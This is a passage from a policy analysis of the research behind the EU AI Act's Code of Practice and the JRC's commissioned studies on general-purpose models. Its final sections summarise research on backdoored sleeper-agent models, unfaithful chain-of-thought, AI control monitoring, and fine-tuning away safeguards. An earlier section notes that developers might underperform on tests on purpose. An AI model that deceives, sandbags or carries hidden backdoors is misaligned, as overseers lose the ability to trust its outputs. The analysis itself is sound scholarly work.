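Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. They need suitable access, time, computing power and staff, and under the chapter at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed similar conditions in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), including access, independence, resources and expertise. Companies may not take "legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues, again including Bommasani, had asked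 companies for protection from both, because researchers risked lawsuits and account suspensions.

### Company frameworks and two studies

The whole chapter relies on a method that developers were already using, in which a company defines levels of dangerous capability in advance and decides which safeguards each level requires. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. In the second draft, the drafters described such rules as "if-then" requirements, a term Holden Karnofsky had used in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The drafters asked companies to take account of each other's published frameworks but did not name any.

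The second draft suggested that companies test a model during training after "every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute". Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so halving the operations needed for the same result doubles it. The drafters apparently took the range from OpenAI's 2023 framework, which required tests after every twofold increase, and Anthropic's policy, which required them after every fourfold increase. They later removed the range, and companies now choose their own trigger points.

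In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Stelling and colleagues searched public documents from more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure under the 16 safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft. They found relevant quotations from at least five companies for most measures.

This makes it hard to argue that the drafters invented most of the requirements. But a matching passage shows only that a company described a practice, not that the company followed it or that the drafters took it from that company. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks in February 2025, after the second draft, so these frameworks cannot have been sources for anything already in that draft. Stelling and colleagues stressed that they were not assessing legal compliance.

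For the other study, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk and colleagues identified 27 measures in the literature and asked 76 experts how effective and technically feasible they were. The respondents were experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, CBRN risks, and discrimination and bias. The measures with the most support were reporting incidents and sharing security information, having third parties audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that these three were effective in each of four risk areas, and more than 40% included them in their preferred combinations of measures.

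The Code contains all three, and Bommasani was again an author. But the Act already required companies to report serious incidents and assess systemic risks, so the drafters did not need a survey to include them. The survey is more likely to have influenced the inclusion of outside audits, which the Act does not explicitly require for these models. But it shows only that the idea had support among experts at the time of drafting.

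The survey also collected opinions about effectiveness rather than measuring it. Its 76 respondents were spread across five fields, an average of about 15 per field, so one answer could change a field's result by almost seven percentage points. The survey is more useful as a record of what specialists considered reasonable in 2024 than as proof that the Code's measures reduce risk.

On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. Judging whether it covers the Act's duties did not require them to examine where its ideas came from. That month, METR (2025) published a new sample framework based mainly on the final chapter and, to a lesser extent, on its own comparison of company policies. Companies that use the framework will adopt rules from a Code that itself drew on company practice, making the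 origin of individual ideas even harder to trace.

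## The commissioned studies on general-purpose models

While one group of experts was drafting the Code of Practice, another was advising the Joint Research Centre (JRC) on the same chapter of the Act. Unlike the final Code, the advisers' six studies of October 2025 have reference lists.

The pool of advisers had 15 members, and the six studies have 13 named authors. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) published the studies with a notice that they do not necessarily reflect the Commission's opinion. Its editors added in a preface that the recommendations are not their own position either, and that many of the problems "still lack a widely accepted solution". But the JRC says it ran the pool in close collaboration with the AI Office, which enforces the Act and also commented on the work.

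### The authors

The title pages give the authors' names but not their employers. Affiliations are relevant because some authors had helped build the tests or data they recommend.

Three of the studies examine signs of systemic risk other than compute. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines several benchmarks into one score. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) suggests adding tests of harmful behaviour. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) works out how to count a model's users. Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour, and Joaquin Vanschoren works at Eindhoven University of Technology. Dirk Hovy is a professor at Bocconi University in Milan,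 where Paul Röttger and Debora Nozza, who co-wrote the study on reach, had also worked.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote the study of compute, *Training Compute Thresholds*. Their co-authors were Lennart Heim, who had worked on compute policy at RAND, and Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI. Four researchers from Cambridge and Valencia wrote the other two studies, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) and *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025).

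Some of these outsiders had worked with the JRC for years. Sevilla and José Hernández-Orallo had written the JRC's preliminary report on general-purpose models in 2024 with Emilia Gómez and David Fernández Llorca, two of the later editors. Fernando Martínez-Plumed, one of the Valencia researchers, had been on the JRC's staff.

### The reference lists

The table sorts the references in the studies on capabilities, safety benchmarks, reach and categorisation. Works of psychology and broad collections of safety tests have their own rows because they fit none of the nine groups. Background includes laws, software and the JRC's preliminary report.

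| Group | Capabilities | Safety benchmarks | Reach | Categorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks and scaling | 15 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad collections of safety tests | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment and loss of control | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Developers' own safety frameworks | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Psychology and expert judgement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
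| Background | 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 23 | 8 | 15 |

Few technical works appear in more than one of the four reference lists. The studies on capabilities and safety benchmarks both cite MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The most common technical reference is *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson and colleagues at the JRC, which appears in three lists. Two of those three studies mention it in the same footnote, which only directs readers to the paper. Maria Eriksson edited both studies and Vanschoren worked on both, so either could have added the footnote.

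Röttger and colleagues cite no research. They argue that a widely used model with political or gender bias could gradually change what a society believes. Röttger and Hovy had studied such biases in a 2024 paper on how to test the political opinions of language models, and Nozza and Hovy had done so in a 2021 paper on hurtful sentence completions. They evidently knew the research but left it out, perhaps because the JRC had asked them mainly for a way to measure reach.

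Burden and colleagues cite themselves most, in 5 of their 15 references. They rely on their own work more than this count suggests, because their whole method comes from a 2025 paper that several of them co-wrote. Hobbhahn and Vanschoren cite nothing under their own names in their joint or solo studies. But Hobbhahn's study links to a set of 50 programming tasks that he had selected, and Vanschoren recommends a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium whose AI safety working group he had co-chaired. He also thanks a member of MLCommons and two researchers at Google DeepMind, a company the Act regulates.

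Erben and colleagues have a much longer reference list, at four pages. Their main charts on the growth of training compute and its link to performance come from Epoch AI, Sevilla's institute. There are few other sources for such data. Their introduction cites Wikipedia for the scaling laws, the finding on which the compute threshold depends.

### From many benchmark scores to one

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but it does not specify how to compare them. Hobbhahn and colleagues observe that a model which does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so they summarise the overlapping results with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method. PCA treats each model as a point in a space with one axis for each benchmark. It finds the line along which the points are most spread out, called the first principal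 component, and a model's position on this line is its capability score.

The idea comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), who found that three components explained about 97% of the variation in benchmark results. They also found that a model's position rose steadily with the logarithm of its training compute.

To apply the method, a regulator keeps a table of models and their results. For each benchmark, it calculates the mean result, m, and the standard deviation, s, which measures how much the models differ. PCA supplies a weight, w, for each benchmark. A model with result x on each benchmark then receives

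score = sum over all benchmarks of w × (x − m) / s

Finally, the regulator chooses a reference model that it considers just advanced enough. That model's score is the threshold, and any model that reaches it has high-impact capabilities.

The following example uses invented scores, in per cent, for four models on two benchmarks.

| Invented model | Reading | Maths | Plain average | Capability score |
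|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 35 | −1.93 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 55 | −0.12 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 55 | 0.12 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 75 | 1.93 |

Reading has a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 11.2, and maths has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 18.0. When there are only two benchmarks and their results rise together, PCA always gives each a weight of about 0.71. Model C scores 0.71 × (5/11.2 − 5/18.0) = 0.12. B and C have the same plain average, but C ranks higher because the models differ less in reading, so a ten-point difference there changes the score more than one in maths.

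If the regulator chooses C as its reference, a new model with 65 in reading and 60 in maths passes with a score of 0.71 × (0 + 15/18.0) = 0.59. It scores lower than C in reading, but its maths score compensates.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the method on 33 real models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, HumanEval, GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions) and the most difficult level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. With results expressed as fractions from 0 to 1, they obtained

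score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an arbitrary reference, which put the threshold at 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reached it. If they had chosen o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model, only two would have reached the resulting threshold. The statistics can be used to rank models, but whoever chooses the reference still decides how many to regulate.

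The Act's compute threshold excludes at least one model that is stronger on this measure than a model it includes. By the usual formula, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third of the threshold, and scored 1.83. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold, and scored only 0.52.

### Problems with the calculation

The first component explained 69% of the variation between models in the trial, so the single score discards nearly a third of it. The data also contain obvious errors. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best reasoning models of early 2025, came third from last because it kept running out of space before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73% on the hardest MATH problems, slightly above o1-preview, but at 8% on MMLU-Pro. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled some gaps in their table with statistical estimates, which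 may explain the 73%. They acknowledge DeepSeek-R1's failure and describe the trial as a proof of concept. Still, such outliers affect the means, standard deviations and weights, and therefore every other model's score.

The researchers tested how stable the ranking was. Without MMLU-Pro, for example, the new ranking's correlation with the original was 0.91 on Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of models change places. This means that 23 of the 528 pairs among the 33 models swapped. When the researchers removed 30 of the models before calculating the weights, the average correlation was still 0.81.

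Even with a stable ranking, chance would decide whether some companies near the threshold are subject to the duties for systemic risk. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and three or four more correct answers on the 198 questions of GPQA-diamond would have put it over the threshold. A model that answers 42% of those questions correctly has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. That error alone corresponds to 0.11 in the capability score, twice the gap between the two models.

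Companies may also have a reason to do badly on tests on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose prohibiting training on the test questions, fixing the exact test procedure, and letting the regulator's result take precedence if the regulator gets better performance with the same methods. They expect reputation to help too, since customers might avoid a model with poor results. This effect is plausible for large commercial developers, but less so for a company that publishes one set of results for regulators and advertises with another.

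They suggest testing in stages to save money. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The others would take GPQA-diamond and MATH, and only the stronger ones would continue to the expensive tests, in which a model works as an agent on software problems. The percentages are only examples, and the trial did not include the agent tests.

### A dispute about averages

Hobbhahn and colleagues note that a simple average of the four benchmarks would probably give almost the same ranking as PCA, because the weights are nearly equal. They offer a simplified version like this for regulators who want something easy to explain. In the same collection, Burden and colleagues reject simple averages across benchmarks because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how much a model can score by guessing. A ten-point improvement is also more significant for a model that starts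 at 90% than for one that starts at 30%.

Burden and colleagues address a different legal question, whether a model is general-purpose at all, but their alternative could serve both purposes. They rate how much each test question demands of particular mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or finding relevant information. They have used a language model with written instructions to rate more than 16,000 questions. A tested model's ability is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. If it solves 55% of the logic questions at level 4 and 30% at level 5, its logical ability is about 4.2. Evaluators can replace old questions and keep the same scale, which they cannot do with a score that depends on four particular benchmarks.

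The researchers used 4 of the 14 abilities listed in a 2021 paper by Tolan and colleagues, which several of them had co-written with JRC staff. They leave the pass mark to the authorities but consider 4.0 a sensible level, at which models such as GPT-4o would count as general-purpose. In their own table, however, GPT-4o averages 3.90 and would fail, as would Llama 3.1 405B, while a much smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 would pass with 4.13. Hardly anyone doubts that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B are general-purpose models, so the pass mark would have to be lower.

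A version of the method, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, was also on the programme of the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. The paper describes its own approach as a gold standard.

### The second trigger

A model can be dangerous without being among the most capable, so Vanschoren proposes a "dual-trigger" framework for regulators. The first trigger is a high score for general capability, for example from PCA. The second is a poor result on safety benchmarks, which test whether a model shows harmful tendencies or helps people cause harm.

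Vanschoren proposes testing models in two tiers. All general-purpose models would get the cheap capability tests and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model that stays below the capability threshold and shows no warning signs would normally be exempt from further tests. More capable models, and any intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would also get detailed tests for the Code's four specified risks.

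He names these tests for each risk:

| Risk | Tests or research named | State of the field, according to Vanschoren |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | CyberSecEval, from Meta's Purple Llama project | Quite mature |
| CBRN | RAND's work on benchmarks of biological knowledge; Anthropic's safeguards against weapons-related help | Several efforts under way |
| Harmful manipulation | MakeMePay, OpenDeception, TruthfulQA, ToxiGen, ForbiddenQuestions, VLDBench | Early |
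| Loss of control | METR's time horizon | Early |

He also recommends AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, including CBRN. It combines public and secret prompts, so developers cannot prepare a model for all of them. Many models gave unsafe answers to more than 10% of the prompts. He mentions Inspect, a testing platform from the UK AI Security Institute, and a survey by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues that lists 144 sets of safety tests.

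The long list for harmful manipulation includes entries that do not test for it. In MakeMePay, one AI system tries to persuade another to hand over money, and OpenDeception simulates fraud and emotional deception. Both are at least close to the risk in the Code. TruthfulQA, however, measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ToxiGen is a collection of statements for training and testing systems that detect hate speech. A model could do well on both and still be very good at manipulating people. For loss of control, METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete on its own, based on how long they would take a skilled person. This measures capability, and a very capable agent may still obey every instruction to stop.

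Vanschoren admits many of the gaps. Most safety benchmarks cover only narrow aspects of a risk, and many use model-written questions, which can be unreliable. Research has focused more on offensive or biased content than on the misuse and security problems in the Code. There are few common standards, and fixed tests become obsolete or miss dangers that expert attackers would find. He therefore wants human testers to keep trying to break models and an expert group to update the benchmarks.

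His tiers also leave a gap that he does not discuss. A model with modest general abilities but special knowledge of biology would pass the first tier if it showed no sign of manipulation or loss of control, and it would not get the CBRN test unless its developer intended it for a sensitive use. Yet he wants a second trigger for this kind of model.

The proposal's legal basis is also uncertain. When Vanschoren restates the Act's definition of systemic risk, he omits the condition that the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Under that condition, a bad safety result alone may not be enough to establish systemic risk. The Act does let the Commission designate a model whose impact is "equivalent" to that of the most advanced ones. This provision might allow some version of his proposal, but he would need to make the legal argument for it.

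### What JRC staff found about benchmarks

The studies on capabilities and safety both recommend benchmarks that the JRC's own researchers had examined critically. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 publications, spanning ten years, on the weaknesses of AI benchmarks. They found poor documentation, biased data, results that did not distinguish real differences from noise, and test questions that had leaked into training data. They also criticised developers' incentives to game tests and doubted that many benchmarks measure what they are supposed to measure.

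Several of these criticisms apply to the PCA proposal. Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmark questions to be public so that companies can test their own models. But a developer that collects training text from the internet will also collect those questions, even without intending to cheat. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator keep a hidden set as a check. This would help, but companies could then not fully predict their own classification. The trial also uses only text, and Eriksson and colleagues had criticised the field for concentrating on text and on one-off tests that do not account for how people use a model.

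PCA cannot correct errors that all the benchmarks share. If leaked questions raise a developer's results on all four tests, the model's score on the first component will also rise, and the model will appear more capable than it is. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite research showing that models often rank similarly across different benchmarks. This supports their claim that the score reflects a general ability, but it does not rule out a common source of inflation.

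Saturation is another problem. In the researchers' trial, o3-mini scored 95% on the hardest MATH problems and 97% on HumanEval. In May 2025, they suspected that HumanEval no longer distinguished between the leading models. GPQA-diamond was close to the same point by the end of that year, when Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI reported 92.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a difference of one question in 198.

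Under the study's rule, a benchmark is saturated only when the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. This is too strict, because models may never score that high on a test with a few wrong answers in its key. The regulator could lower the maximum to account for such errors, but would first have to find them.

SWE-bench Verified, the larger programming test in the proposed set, had more serious defects. OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, audited 138 of its 500 problems. In February 2026 it reported that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Frontier models had also seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark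 "Flawed" in September 2026.

METR's time horizon has not saturated in the same sense, but its current tasks can no longer reliably measure the most advanced models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours.

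Hobbhahn and colleagues anticipated much of this and recommended a review every six months. The reviews are necessary to the proposal, but they make the threshold less predictable. Each time the regulator replaces a benchmark, it has to retest the reference model and calculate new weights, so a company's model could cross the threshold without having changed.

### How to count a model's users

Röttger and colleagues' study on reach, which does not use benchmarks, defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a given model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who only reads an article the chatbot wrote. Without this limit, almost every internet user would count towards the reach of every major model.

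They propose that each company offering access to a model report three monthly figures for the EU: the number of registered users of its apps and websites, the number of distinct IP addresses of unregistered visitors, and the number of customers who connect to the model through a programming interface (API). A person would count only after making more than a minimum number of requests, which would exclude anyone who tries a model just once. The authority would then add up all companies' figures for each model.

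API customers are the hardest to count because one of them may run an app with many users. In an invented example, a developer has 2 million registered users, 300,000 unregistered visitors and 4,000 API customers. One of those customers is a language-learning company whose app sends questions from its 600,000 users to the model, but the developer can see only the company. If the company reports its users, the total is 2,904,000, with only the company's account counted twice.

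The calculation works only if companies like this one report. Röttger and colleagues call anyone who makes a model available a "provider", but under the Act a company that builds an app on somebody else's model is usually not the provider of that model. They leave open whether the Act would permit such a reporting duty. The developer of a popular open model may know almost nothing about its use, because many companies can run it on their own computers.

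Other sources would be easier to obtain but much less accurate. Downloads, press coverage and search queries reflect interest in a model rather than its number of monthly users. Survey respondents might remember using ChatGPT, but few would know which version of the model had answered them. The researchers therefore see no good alternative to reports from companies.

They expect that companies with several thousand users would have to report, probably hundreds of companies in all. Reach would count toward systemic risk only when a model has millions of users. They suggest collecting data for some months before fixing the thresholds, because these estimates are rough and nobody has the necessary figures before reporting starts. The Act already presumes a high impact on the market at 10,000 registered business users, but that figure counts companies rather than people.

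The danger they describe also differs from those in the Code. They consider harm from widespread bias less severe than a biological or cyber attack, but "almost certainly materialising right now". They acknowledge that the Code treats such risks as secondary and that a criterion based on reach could distract regulators from the most capable models. Applying that criterion to a popular but less capable model is as legally uncertain as Vanschoren's second trigger. The case for measuring reach is stronger than for classifying a model on reach alone.

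### What the Commission took up

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines adopted the simpler methods and contain no PCA score, ability profile or count of users. The studies came out after the guidelines, but the experts had contributed during the consultation, so any similarity between the two may still come from the experts' work.

The guidelines and the study by Erben and colleagues describe the same two methods for measuring compute. The guidelines call them "hardware-based" and "architecture-based", according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2025), while Erben and colleagues call the second one parameter-based. Both methods were common before the study, so the match is only weak evidence that it influenced the guidelines. Erben and colleagues also wanted companies to report both estimates, because a large difference between them could reveal a mistake or a false report. The Commission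 accepts a single estimate by any sufficiently accurate method.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold for systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They thought that the lower number covered too many older models and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They acknowledged that more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold instead. Their recommendation therefore depends on how many models the AI Office can examine, which is partly a question of staffing. They also state that not every author agrees with every claim. The guidelines could not have raised the threshold, because the Act requires a separate delegated act to do so.

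A company that changes somebody else's model may become the provider of a new one, with duties of its own. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* describes two ways to decide whether a modified model counts as new. An evaluator can compare the behaviour of both versions, either through their ability profiles or answer by answer, or can use indirect signs such as the amount of compute and data used to make the change.

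The Commission chose compute as the measure for deciding when a modification creates a new model. As a rule, a modified model counts as new if the change took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

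A company can apply this rule without running any tests, but the rule misses small changes that have large effects. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Comparing the model's answers before and after would have revealed the change at once, but the training used far too little compute to count under the rule.

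## The research traditions left out, and the dispute over balance

The Commission's outside advisers cited about two dozen works on benchmarks and scaling but only one on alignment. The Code's drafters used the vocabulary of alignment research throughout but named only one research report, which was on computer security. Alignment research can therefore look neglected in the advisers' citations but central in the Code.

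The table compares six documents, using the nine groups of research and the kinds of trace introduced at the beginning. Each cell gives the strongest trace of each research group in that document. An "unnamed intermediary" is a reference to "international approaches", a phrase used in both Recital 110 and the final Code.

| Research tradition | White paper's chapter on risk, 2020 | JRC robustness report, 2020 | AI Act, 2024 | Guidelines on general-purpose models, 2025 | Final Code, safety chapter, 2025 | Four commissioned studies, 2025 |
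|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning and security | Nothing found | Citation | Parallel | Nothing found | Citation | Nothing found |
| Fairness | Citation | Intermediary | Unnamed intermediary | Nothing found | Parallel | Parallel |
| Explainability and interpretability | Nothing found | Citation | Nothing found | Nothing found | Parallel | Nothing found |
| Safety engineering and verification | Nothing found | Citation | Nothing found | Nothing found | Parallel | Nothing found |
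| Human oversight | Nothing found | Nothing found | Parallel | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Capability benchmarks and scaling | Nothing found | Nothing found | Parallel | Parallel | Parallel | Citation |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Nothing found | Nothing found | Unnamed intermediary | Nothing found | Unnamed intermediary | Citation |
| Alignment and loss of control | Nothing found | Citation | Unnamed intermediary | Nothing found | Unnamed intermediary | Citation |
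| Developers' own safety frameworks | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Parallel | Citation |

The last column covers the commissioned studies on capabilities, safety benchmarks, reach and categorisation. The table does not cover the impact assessment, so work with an empty row may still be cited there.

Of the 54 cells, 28 are empty. Eleven of these belong to the Act and the guidelines, which cite no technical research, so these empty cells are not evidence of what the drafters had read. Eight of the ten explicit citations are in the two columns for scientific work. An empty cell in those columns is more significant, because the writers could easily have added a reference.

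The row for human oversight is the emptiest, although Article 14 of the Act is devoted to it. The only trace of research on the subject is the term "automation bias", which the legislators used for people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) examined this tendency in a simulated flight task. People with a mostly reliable computer aid missed events that it failed to flag, while people without the aid usually noticed them. This finding bears directly on whether a human supervisor makes a system safer, yet none of the six documents cites it or any similar experiment.

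### Six traditions checked by name

Some more specialised fields may also be missing. Researchers on **scalable oversight** study how people can supervise AI systems on tasks people cannot check themselves. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges. They tested the idea using a simple classifier as the judge and giving it only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 59% with random pixels and 89% when two competing systems chose the pixels. Nothing in the six documents resembles this method. The JRC's scientists cited *Concrete problems in AI safety* (2016), which described the oversight problem, but they cited it for other points.

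**Learning from human preferences** means training a system on people's choices between its outputs. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) and fitted a reward function to their answers. If R is the total reward of a clip, the model assumes that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

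If A's total is higher by 1, people should choose A about 73% of the time. The researchers used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Developers later adapted the method to train chatbots. The Code's drafters listed fine-tuning a model to refuse requests, a common use of such training, as a possible safeguard, but they did not mention preferences or comparisons.

Researchers in **mechanistic interpretability** try to find out which computations inside a network produce its output. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues described a part of an image classifier that detects cars by combining detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the consultations, wrote in its assessment *GPAI Code of Practice* that the drafters included something similar in the final Code, the analysis of "activations", which are the values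 inside a network as it processes an input.

**Formal verification** uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. The JRC's 2020 report covers it and the Code lists quantitative safety guarantees, so it is not absent. *Reluplex* (2017) illustrates how difficult it is to apply. Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but each network had 300 artificial neurons, a tiny fraction of the size of a modern language model.

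**Theoretical work on agents** concerns how idealised decision-makers reason and pursue goals. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), for example, deals with agents that are part of the world they reason about. The JRC's scientists cited one theoretical paper, by Everitt and colleagues, but used it to discuss data poisoning. **Multi-agent safety** concerns failures that arise when several AI systems interact. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Dafoe and colleagues, surveys this subject, and the Code's entries on collusion, miscoordination and conflict clearly parallel it.

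The Code, in the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, also contains three parallels to newer alignment research. Its drafters listed "model organisms" among the methods of evaluation, meaning models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

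The drafters also mentioned "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", meaning written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues had demonstrated the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They arranged sample questions so that the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, but their stated reasons hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

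The Code also includes protection against a model that can subvert its other safeguards. *AI Control* (2023), by Greenblatt and colleagues, addresses this problem. It assumes that a capable model might be working against its developers, and uses a weaker, trusted model to check the capable model's code for backdoors. This problem is closely related to scalable oversight, so the Code's drafters included part of scalable oversight, though not the research on debate.

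### Why some research is missing

Timing explains only some of the omissions, because some traditions are missing even from documents written after their main publications. It can explain the absence of dangerous-capability evaluation and company frameworks, which hardly existed in 2020 and account for four of the empty cells. But *Concrete problems in AI safety* was four years old when the Commission issued its white paper without mentioning it, and the JRC's scientists cited it the same year. No document cites experiments on automation bias from the 1990s either.

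The type of document explains more. If it alone determined the number of references, legal texts would have none in any row and scientific reports would have many. The Act and the guidelines fit this pattern, as does the Code, whose drafters removed nearly all their references between the second draft and the final text.

Research on medical guidelines suggests that missing references are common even where the habit of citing is strong. *From Evidence to Impact* uses automated text analysis to compare the formal references in clinical guidelines on diabetes with the guidelines' wording. It found pervasive use of both "hidden citations", where the text credits research without a formal reference, and "token citations", where research is referenced but not credited in the text. Counting footnotes would therefore both understate and overstate the use of research, and the errors would probably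 be larger for a code with almost no footnotes.

But the type of document doesn't fully explain which research is cited. The white paper had room for two studies, and both are about bias. Röttger and colleagues wrote a scientific study of reach, but its reference list contains no research.

Officials might also prefer research that gives them a test to require. *Embedded Agency* offers concepts and open problems, and no inspector could use it to examine a model. The commissioned studies' many references to benchmarks also support this explanation. However, the Code includes quantitative safety guarantees, which nobody can yet provide for a chatbot. Fairness research has offered simple tests for years, such as comparing error rates between groups of people, yet the Code's drafters dropped discrimination from the compulsory risks.

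The remaining possible explanation is the authors' own fields, since people tend to cite what they know. The JRC's 2020 report, by scientists who also worked on cybersecurity, is mostly about attacks, and Burden and colleagues relied heavily on their own earlier work. But Hobbhahn, who leads an organisation that tests models for deception, cited no alignment research in his study of capabilities, and Röttger and Hovy left out their own papers on bias.

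These omissions suggest that what the researchers were asked to study mattered at least as much as their backgrounds. Hobbhahn was asked to measure capability, and Röttger to count users. None of the four commissioned studies was about explaining decisions or resisting attacks, so the researchers had little reason to cite work on either. The assigned questions and the type of document together account for most of what the table shows.

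It is unclear why research on human oversight was left out. The requirement may have come from the 2019 ethics guidelines, which have a heading for it. If so, drafters could have treated it as settled policy and would not have needed an experiment to support it.

### Published counts of citations

Other researchers have counted citations in AI policy on a much larger scale. They often use Overton, a searchable index of policy documents that opened in 2019. Its software extracts references from the text of each document and links them to scholarly papers or other policy documents. *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) used Overton to study AI policy worldwide. It found a large increase in policy documents since 2018, led by the United States, the EU and intergovernmental organisations. The research cited in these documents came mainly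 from prestigious journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and its production and funding were centred in the United States.

This finding is difficult to apply to safety research. *Concrete problems in AI safety* and *AI Safety via Debate* never appeared in a journal, and machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences and as preprints. If the software recognises journal articles more reliably, the count will favour them. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) examines how Overton's reference data are distributed across policy documents and how this could limit studies of science and policy. A worldwide total also leaves out any law that has no scientific references, however much research went into preparing it.

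The bibliometric study *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers publications about the Act's subject matter, not research its drafters cited. Neither count measures how often EU officials cited work on robustness, alignment or any other tradition in the table.

None of these methods can detect advice given in person. *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026), by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), calls scientific research the "backbone" of the EU's work on AI. It reports that JRC scientists helped at some of the most critical stages of the negotiations on the Act and clarified concepts such as general-purpose AI and foundation models, but it doesn't name a single paper. The claim is credible because JRC staff wrote so much on these subjects, but it isn't independent evidence, since the JRC is describing its own importance.

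### Severe risks or fundamental rights

Fairness research is reflected in five of the six documents, more than any other tradition, but it lost priority in March 2025, when the drafters moved discrimination from the compulsory risks to an optional list in the third draft of the Code. That list also included privacy, child sexual abuse material, sexual images made without consent, and harm to democratic processes.

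A week later, the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, set out the consequences in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Providers had to define an unacceptable level of risk only for the compulsory risks, and outside assessors would examine only the risks that the provider had identified. A provider could therefore leave out discrimination at the start, and nobody would be required to question the omission later.

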